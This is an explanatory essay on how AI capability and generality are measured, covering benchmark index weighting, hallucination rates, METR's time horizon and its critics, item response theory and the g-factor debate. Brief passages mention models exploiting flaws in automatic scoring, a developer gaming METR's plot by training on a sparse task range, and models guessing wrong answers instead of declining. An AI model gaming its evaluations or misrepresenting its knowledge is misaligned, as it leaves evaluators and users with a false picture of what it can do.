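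GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index in September and 57 in October. The model was the same, but Artificial Analysis had changed the index by adding some tests, removing others and giving more weight to private ones. It had good reasons for such changes. For example, its September update dropped a science test that had become saturated and moved weight to private test sets to make the index harder to game. But those reasons concern the quality of the tests, not how much science should count.

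Testers can also weight problems unintentionally by adding up raw scores. Hernández-Orallo points out that if a system can score between 0 and 1 on one problem and between 0 and 10,000 on another, the second will dominate the average.

### Jagged profiles

Broad rankings can hide large differences between models. In November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, the figure was 4%, according to the company's "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1" from late October.

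These figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that allows models to say they don't know. The company calls the figure a "hallucination rate" and calculates it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined to answer)

A low rate doesn't require any knowledge, since a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. If admitting ignorance 95% of the time counts as a task, none of the leading models tested at that time dominated MiniCPM5-1B. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that the test's overall score guards against this by subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving nothing for declining. Suppose one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another knows 50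 and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first scores about 60 − 24 = 36, and the second scores 50 − 2 = 48.

Astra scored 62 on the full index and Argon scored 50. Argon leads by 55 points on not guessing, but the index gives that measure so little weight that the lead is worth less than 3 points overall. If the index is a simple weighted average of scores out of 100, Astra is about 15 points ahead on everything else, and Argon would overtake it if not guessing made up more than about 22% of the total. A publisher of medical advice might well want to give it that much weight.

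Models that solve famous mathematical problems seem to be poor at choosing what research to work on. This may be an example of a *jagged profile*, in which a system is above human level on some tasks and below it on others. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals, each pair scored at least two points apart by one researcher who felt strongly confident.

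Other researchers gave the same proposal the higher score an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed about half the time, or roughly chance, though a version of it called Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance ("GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE"). OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

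The comparison with people is less clear than it looks from these numbers. The researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Before those discussions, and without any filtering for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The benchmark also has only 92 pairs, so tossing a coin will often give a score anywhere from 40% to 60%. And nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model's answer might sometimes have been right when it differed from the researchers' answer.

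However, some of the disagreement must be the models' error. Although the order of two proposals has nothing to do with their quality, Baig and colleagues found that swapping it changed a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature in four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers published in 2026. The study therefore draws on what researchers went on to do as well as their opinions. The models covered the same topics and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the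 largest in expected success. The papers had an advantage here, because ideas that fail are less likely to be published.

Research judgment is partly related to other skills. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces Taste-Bench, which tests how well models choose between directions in long tasks, and compares 11 models' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The correlation was 0.63, so models that scored higher on programming tended to choose better. But the top four models on SWE-bench Verified were within 4 points of one another there and spread across 10.7 points on Taste-Bench, so their programming scores would be very little help in choosing among them for judgment.

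Users also notice this unevenness. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is his impression from user feedback, which was mostly negative and did not come from a random sample.

### What counts as one task, and as one system

A tester can change a ranking by dividing the tasks differently, even if the weights stay the same. If the tester splits "cook dinner" into "cook a main course", "make a salad" and "bake a dessert", and robot C can do all three, then C can do five tasks and B can still do four. This has the same effect as counting "cook dinner" three times.

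Dividing tasks can also undo dominance. Suppose we add "do the laundry" to the list, and none of the three robots can do it. B still dominates A. But if we split the job into loading the machine and folding the clothes, and A can fold but B can't, then neither dominates the other.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which nine AI models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. None of them got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, mainly because the robots were bad at grasping things. All nine earned full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages. If the test scored only finished laundry, every model would get zero, so walking and grasping would need separate scores to show what the models could do.

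What counts as part of the system is also a choice. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with a modified version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. If a system must succeed at least 80% of the time for a task to count as one it can do, the model can do this task only with the modified software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, depending on the harness.

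Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, think that such cases show something about intelligence itself. They define it as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an "agent-in-context", which can include tools, language and other people. They compare this to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, which will light any bulb screwed into it. No one or two of these parts can light a bulb, so only the whole circuit has that disposition. Similarly, they say, an agent may lose its ability to do a task when its context changes.

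Barack and Jaegle conclude that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable, meaning that no single scale can measure it. They are right that a set of tasks belongs to a model together with its tools and surroundings, but this makes comparisons conditional on the context, not impossible. We can compare two batteries by putting each into the same circuit and seeing which bulbs light up, and we can compare two models by giving them the same harness. The result may depend on the circuit, since a socket that suits one battery may not suit the other.

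### Two orderings from theory

Some theorists have tried to rank agents without choosing numerical weights. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) ranks agents by how far they can count in the *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω + 1 and so on. A computer program can stand for an ordinal. One that prints nothing stands for 0, and one that prints only that program stands for 1. A program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints, so one that forever prints the programs for 0, 1, 2, … stands for ω.

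Alexander imagines an agent shut in an empty room with nothing to do but prove theorems. He defines its intelligence level as the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every ordinal for which it knows a valid program. He conjectures that each new step beyond all the previous patterns takes more intelligence than the one before, so he thinks ordinals are a natural measure of intelligence.

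If intelligence is measured in ordinals, a master agent can spend eternity designing agents that are each at least one level more intelligent than the last, but all less intelligent than itself. The designs can have levels 1, 2, 3, … while the master stays at ω, which is greater than every finite level. This is impossible on a scale of ordinary numbers, because scores that rise by at least one point each time eventually pass any fixed score, including the master's.

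Alexander also proves that agent A is more intelligent than agent B if A knows a program that lists everything B knows and also knows that B is never wrong. The proof takes three steps:

1. A writes a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. Because A knows that B is never wrong, A knows that its own program is valid, and it stands for an ordinal greater than all of B's.
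3. A then writes a program that prints that one, which takes A past B's level.

Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so there can't be an endless chain of agents in which each has this knowledge of the next. Alexander takes this as evidence against an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines keep designing more intelligent machines. The argument is weakest in assuming that designers have such knowledge of what they build. AlphaGo's engineers had its complete code but still had to watch it play to find out how good it was.

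The agents are also highly idealized. They know every logical consequence of what they know, believe nothing false, and never act or observe anything. Alexander admits that real intelligence probably can't be put in a single order, and compares his measure to an IQ score. His measure ranks every pair of agents because it is based on one task, naming ordinals, which amounts to giving that task all the weight.

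In "Intelligence via ultrafilters" (2019), Alexander treats environments as voters instead. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. Simple majority voting doesn't work, because it can go around in a circle. Suppose three robots get these scores:

| Robot | Cooking | Sewing | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Robot P beats robot Q at cooking and driving, Q beats robot R at cooking and sewing, and R beats P at sewing and driving. If each task counts as one vote, each robot loses to another by two votes to one.

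Alexander avoids circular rankings by deciding in advance which groups of environments win a vote. The group of all environments wins, a winning group still wins if environments are added to it, and the overlap of two winning groups wins. If the environments are split into two groups, exactly one wins. Suppose P does at least as well as Q throughout one winning group, and Q does at least as well as R throughout another. Then P does at least as well as R throughout the overlap of those two groups, which also wins, so the ranking is consistent.

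With a finite number of environments, these rules always make one environment a dictator. In the example with three tasks, suppose that no task wins on its own. Then every pair of tasks must win. Cooking and sewing overlap with cooking and driving only in cooking, so cooking wins on its own, which contradicts the assumption. With infinitely many environments, there doesn't have to be a dictator. Mathematicians can prove that some sets of winning groups follow the rules without a dictator, but they cannot write one out in full.

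The voting rule also ignores the size of a win, so an agent that is slightly better on a winning group of tasks beats one that is much better on all the others. The rule still uses weights, because calling a group winning or losing gives it a weight of 1 or 0, and someone has to decide which groups get a 1.

### Whether "more general" can do without weights

For a finite list of tasks, dominance ranks exactly the pairs on which all positive weights agree. If B dominates A, B has the higher total under every choice of positive weights. If A can do even one task that B can't, a large enough weight on that task puts A ahead. "More general" can have a meaning without weights, but that meaning doesn't rank Astra and Argon, or most other pairs that a buyer would want to compare. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence ranks every pair because it adopts one particular set of weights.

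Counting tasks also poorly captures what people usually mean by "general". Robot B's two extra tasks, watering plants and feeding a cat, are both mostly pouring something into a container. C's one extra task involves chopping, heating and timing several things at once. Many people would call C the more general robot, though it can do fewer tasks. To defend that view, they would have to judge how similar the tasks are or how difficult each one is, which counting doesn't require.

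A tester can narrow the range of acceptable weights without settling on one set. Suppose the family agrees only that no chore should count more than twice as much as any other. If the smallest weight is 1, B's chores, watering the plants and feeding the cat, together count for at least 2, and C's chore, cooking dinner, counts for at most 2, so C can never rank above B. Whether A ranks above C still depends on whether the family would rather have the plants watered or dinner cooked.

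## Ordering systems by how difficult a task they can do

On some sets of tasks, dominance alone is enough to rank systems, so nobody has to choose weights. In a high-jump contest, anyone who can clear 1.80 meters can also clear 1.60 and 1.40. So unless two jumpers can clear exactly the same bars, one dominates the other. The number of bars a jumper can clear also determines which ones they are. If a jumper can clear only three of five bars, they are the lowest three.

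Researchers call such a ladder a *Guttman scale*, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who studied such scales in the 1940s. Success at any task implies success at every easier one. School arithmetic comes close, with single-digit addition at the bottom, then subtraction, multiplication and long division. Four tasks allow 16 patterns of success and failure, but only five fit the scale (no successes, the first task only, the first two, and so on). Pupils make slips, so researchers count how many answers don't fit. If ten pupils each try four tasks and 2 of the 40 answers don't fit, the scale reproduces 95%. Researchers usually require at least 90%, but tasks that nearly everyone passes will meet that requirement whether or not they form a scale.

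Pupils master long division last because it uses subtraction and multiplication, and because schools teach it last. A pocket calculator can do long division but can't count the apples in a picture, which most children can do before they start school. If we add counting apples as the easiest task, the order still holds for pupils but not for the calculator. The order of difficulty therefore depends on who or what is doing the tasks, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

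### Ability, difficulty and slope

Even a good jumper sometimes knocks down a low bar. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams, replaces the certainties of the ladder with probabilities. A standard version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the slope, which controls how quickly success becomes more likely as ability rises. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose Ana has an ability of 2:

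| Difficulty of the task | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.01% |

With a very steep slope, Ana nearly always succeeds below her level and nearly always fails above it, which is a Guttman scale again.

If tasks have different slopes, they may not have a single order of difficulty. For example, one task might have b = 0 and a slope of a = 0.5, and another b = 1 and a = 3. A pupil with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance at the first and a 5% chance at the second. For a pupil with an ability of 2, the chances are 73% and 95%, so the first task is easier for the weaker pupil but harder for the stronger one.

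Analysts estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed answers most likely. Difficulties estimated from people's answers show how hard the tasks are for people, and including AI models among the test-takers can change the estimates. Chess ratings have a similar limitation. The Elo system uses essentially the same formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo points out that match results are relative to the other participants.

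### Capability and generality

In the formula above, the slope belongs to the task. Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed in 2021 that the steepness of a *system's* own curve shows how general it is. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system gets right. They define

- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- spread: s = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)
- generality: 1/s

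Take three systems and tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | unlimited |
| Y | everything up to 3, half from 3 to 7, nothing harder | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Z | half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three systems would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty. But X fails only tasks above a certain difficulty, while Z fails many easy tasks and solves some of the hardest. Z might, for example, be able to do any task involving chess and nothing else.

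Separating capability from generality lets us say that a system has become more capable without becoming more general. It also means that a system that can do every task up to difficulty 1, and nothing harder, counts as perfectly general, although most people would call it less general than Y, which can do all of those tasks and many others.

The curve doesn't show why a system fails half the tasks at some level. It might always solve the same half, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each one. The first system is narrow and the second is unreliable, but they get the same generality score. The score also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. If a machine fails only the tasks that are hardest for it, its failures may still seem scattered across difficulty levels when the tester ranks tasks by how hard they are for humans.

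### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to measure difficulty without reference to who passes in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which describes levels of one demand a question can make, from 0 to "5 or more", and gives three sample questions per level. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality*, how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and *volume*, how long the question would take a competent person. In one puzzle, a girl will look for her marble where she left it because she didn't see another child move it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.

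OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels the people agreed on. The ratings also showed that a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning made considerable demands on most of the other abilities too.

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit a logistic curve, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of about 3,800 natural science questions right, and its ability was 4.3. If the test included hundreds of copies of each level-5 question, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at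 each level would be the same. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either.

The 18 abilities make up the model's *profile*, which a tester can compare with the demands of a new question. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low. Among the 15 models in the study, larger ones had higher levels of knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step before answering did better at logic, numbers and understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested understanding other minds.

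To check whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model that used a question's 18 ratings, and a figure for how hard its answer is to guess, to estimate each AI model's chance of getting it right. They then measured how often a question the AI model got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random estimates would score 50%, and so would using the AI model's average score as the estimate for every question. The estimates based on the ratings scored about 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for tasks left out of the training, and 75% for whole benchmarks left out. A language model that they trained on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored only 79% on new ones.

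These are good results for 19 numbers per question, but 75% still means putting one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models, which are the most like today's leading systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but a test built on them can still have too few hard questions. *Scales++* (2025) has since used the same kind of ratings to choose smaller test sets that are cheaper to run.

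Zhou and colleagues rate volume separately because a tester can make a test harder by bundling easy tasks. A model that gets each simple sum right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right, although none of the ten takes more skill than the others.

### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure of a task's difficulty is how long it takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To avoid the bundling problem, METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task. A typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault.

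As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking the task for errors. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that matches up payments made in different currencies and time zones. It took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

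The AI model then attempts each task six times inside a harness that supplies tools, and automatic checks score the result. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and H is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

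This is the item response formula, with the logarithm of the task's length as its difficulty, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen. The slope a is the change per doubling of length. With a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.7, a model has a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task, 50% for an 8-hour task, 67% for a 4-hour task and 80% for a 2-hour task. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% one. In general,

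H₈₀ = H₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/a)

since the odds at 80% are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386.

Real models have had shallower slopes. GPT-5's horizons on METR's original set of tasks were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, which implies a slope of about 0.57. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for that model, a slope of about 0.4. Its 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, so it was much better at long tasks without being much more dependable on short ones.

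A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon may also have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular five-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So how long a task takes people only partly reflects how difficult it is for GPT-5.

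*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. The leading models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

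To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) described a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take people eight hours or more, and said that few of the 228 were beyond the latest models. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as 5 to 66 hours.

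Technical choices in the analysis make more difference when there is so little data at the top of the range. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone must design each one and several people must work on it for days. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says an incomplete set of human times for the earlier tasks took several researcher-years to collect. People are also becoming less useful as a standard. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

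The tasks at which models are still weaker are often hard to score. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result fits easily on the original curve, which requires a clear success or failure for every attempt.

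METR has also tried comparing costs, which doesn't require a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The first test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 each, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure has no built-in ceiling, but so far it covers only one project.

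### Objections to the time horizon

Critics object first to the choice of tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived. Computers score them automatically, the model doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting costs. METR itself had pointed out these differences and found that models did worse on messier tasks. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

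Data from a workplace suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

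Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates both what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving. OpenAI's figures for March, 23% and 13%, put the 50% point at just under an hour, so it has doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's data. However, this calculation extends the March curve to tasks shorter than any in the data, and people estimated the lengths of OpenAI's tasks instead of timing them. Both sets of figures may be right about their own tasks. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to apply the "27 hours" figure to work in general, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks badly.

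The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and it has no fixed rule for selecting them.

Gaps in the set can also distort a single model's result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. There seem to have been only six samples in that range, mostly cybersecurity puzzles, so a company could have raised its model's horizon substantially by training it on such puzzles.

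Critics also ask whether the right people set the times. Witkin objects that METR's sample is very small and drawn from its own circle. METR says its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, because the people it hires don't know the project and have to work out how it fits together. It therefore compares the AI with a new hire or a freelancer. *WeirdML Time Horizons* says that in some cases the people also had help from AI, which would make the tasks look shorter.

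An error that changes every task time by the same factor would not affect the doubling time. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon should be half as long, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which would change the doubling time. Such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers.

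This matters most for the longest tasks, because people have timed so few of them. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. A horizon of 27 hours therefore depends heavily on how well experts can guess how long a job would take. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months, but nobody has a comparable set of timed month-long tasks to check this forecast against. Some people expect a slowdown, and METR replies that it sees no sign of one in its data. That is a fair reason to prefer an exponential curve for the past, but a curve that later flattens out can look just like an exponential at first.

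In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and says that unreliability is the main problem with these systems. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown in a similar way. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. A 50% success rate is still useful for some purposes. If a user can recognize a correct answer and each attempt has an independent 50% chance, five attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. But retrying would not have helped with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, and a wrong medical dose or a deleted database may leave no chance to try again.

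### Ngo's t-AGI

METR's horizon orders models by the length of the software tasks they complete. In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a similar ordering for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it does better than most human experts who have time t to work on them. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts who get a minute per task, such as answering questions about a short passage. A one-hour AGI would have to beat experts who get an hour for tasks such as sitting an exam or writing a short article.

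If the list of tasks is fixed and extra time never makes an expert's work worse, a system that beats an expert who has an hour for a task would also beat the same expert with only a minute. Under this definition, every one-hour AGI on that list is therefore also a one-minute AGI, and we can rank any two systems by the largest t they reach, even if one is much better at law and the other at physics. This ranking is less reliable if the tasks change with t, as they do in the examples above. A system might write better one-hour articles than most experts but be worse than they are at recognizing what is happening in a one-minute video.

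A 27-hour time horizon does not make a model a 27-hour AGI. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the horizon requires a model's work to meet a fixed standard half the time. Ngo's definition requires a system to do better than most experts at most kinds of thinking. In Ying and colleagues' games, ordinary people with two minutes to play did far better than Claude Opus 4.5, although the model's horizon on software tasks was nearly five hours. Games are only a small part of what people do with their minds, so this result doesn't establish the longest time for which the model met Ngo's definition.

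Whether a system counts as a one-day AGI depends on which cognitive tasks the tester includes. Suppose a system beats experts on 60 programming tasks when they have a full day for each, but loses to experts on 40 tasks about reading people's faces when they have only one minute for each. It is a one-day AGI on that list because it wins on most of the 100 tasks. If the tester adds 30 more tasks about faces and the system loses those too, it wins on only 60 of 130 and is no longer even a one-minute AGI.

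## Whether many test scores reflect one general ability

If one ability determined success at all tasks, any varied set of tasks would rank systems in roughly the same order, so a tester's choice of tasks would matter much less. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people have such an ability, and researchers now apply the statistical methods from that debate to AI models.

### The general factor in people

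In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. In one of his tables, results in classics correlated at 0.83 with results in French and at 0.63 with results in music. All 15 correlations among the six measures in that table were positive. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and they have found it in nearly every varied set of mental tests since.

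Spearman invented *factor analysis* to explain such tables. The method supposes that a few hidden quantities, or factors, influence many scores at once. With a single general factor, g, a person's score on test j is

zⱼ = λⱼ · g + eⱼ

Here zⱼ is the score in standard units, which put every test on the same scale, and eⱼ is whatever affects that test alone, including luck. The *loading* λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on g. If the eⱼ are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

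rⱼₖ = λⱼ · λₖ

In Spearman's table, classics has a loading of 0.96 and music 0.65. Their product is 0.62, close to the actual correlation of 0.63 between the two subjects. Multiplying the six loadings in pairs this way reproduces all 15 correlations to within 0.06.

The square of a test's loading on g is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. Across intelligence tests, this share usually averages about 40 to 50%, although *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the upper end at 60%. A person can therefore still do much better on some tests than on others. If g accounts for 50% of the variation on a test, someone with a higher g than five people in six would still have about a one-in-six chance of scoring below average on that test.

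Spearman thought that g reflected a real general ability, which he compared to mental energy, and that this ability caused the correlations among test scores. Most psychologists who use g still interpret it as a cause of some kind. g also predicts school results, job performance, income and health. But it could be a summary of the scores, much as a price index summarizes prices without setting them. Factor analysis can't determine which interpretation is right, because analysts can usually describe the same correlations equally well with several factors and no general one.

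### Thomson's alternative

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent abilities, and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities, each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities it uses. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, which is half of what each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A factor analyst would find a general factor that accounts for half the variation, as in real intelligence tests, although nothing in these imaginary minds is general. If test j draws on a share pⱼ of the abilities, then

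rⱼₖ = √pⱼ · √pₖ

This is Spearman's formula with √pⱼ as the loading, so a table of correlations alone can't show which of them was right.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that on Thomson's account the correlations would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but that such tests appear impossible to make. Some evidence fits Thomson's account poorly. Scores for repeating a list of digits forward and backward are only modestly correlated, even though the two tasks seem to use many of the same abilities. Scores on vocabulary tests and puzzles about abstract patterns correlate strongly, although the tests seem to have little in common. According to a third theory, *mutualism*, abilities start out unrelated and then help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from a history book.

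### Other animals

The evidence for a general factor in other animals is mixed. In mice, one factor accounts for about 55 to 60% of the differences between individuals on learning tests. An analysis of published reports on 62 primate species found a factor that accounted for 47% of the variation between species in traits such as tool use, innovation and learning from others. A 2012 study of individual chimpanzees found clusters of abilities instead of a general factor. Both results could be right, because species with larger brains might be better at everything while the members of each species have unrelated strengths.

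A 2020 review of many animal studies found an average correlation of only 0.18 between tasks. If five tasks all had that correlation with one another, the largest component would account for 34% of the variation. That share is less substantial than it may seem, because the largest component would account for 20% even if the five tasks were uncorrelated.

### One scale for AI models

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and that the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with a model's size, measured by how many internal numbers training adjusts. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, more than is usual in people. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless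 preferred to call this general *achievement* rather than general intelligence. They thought the scores resembled crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

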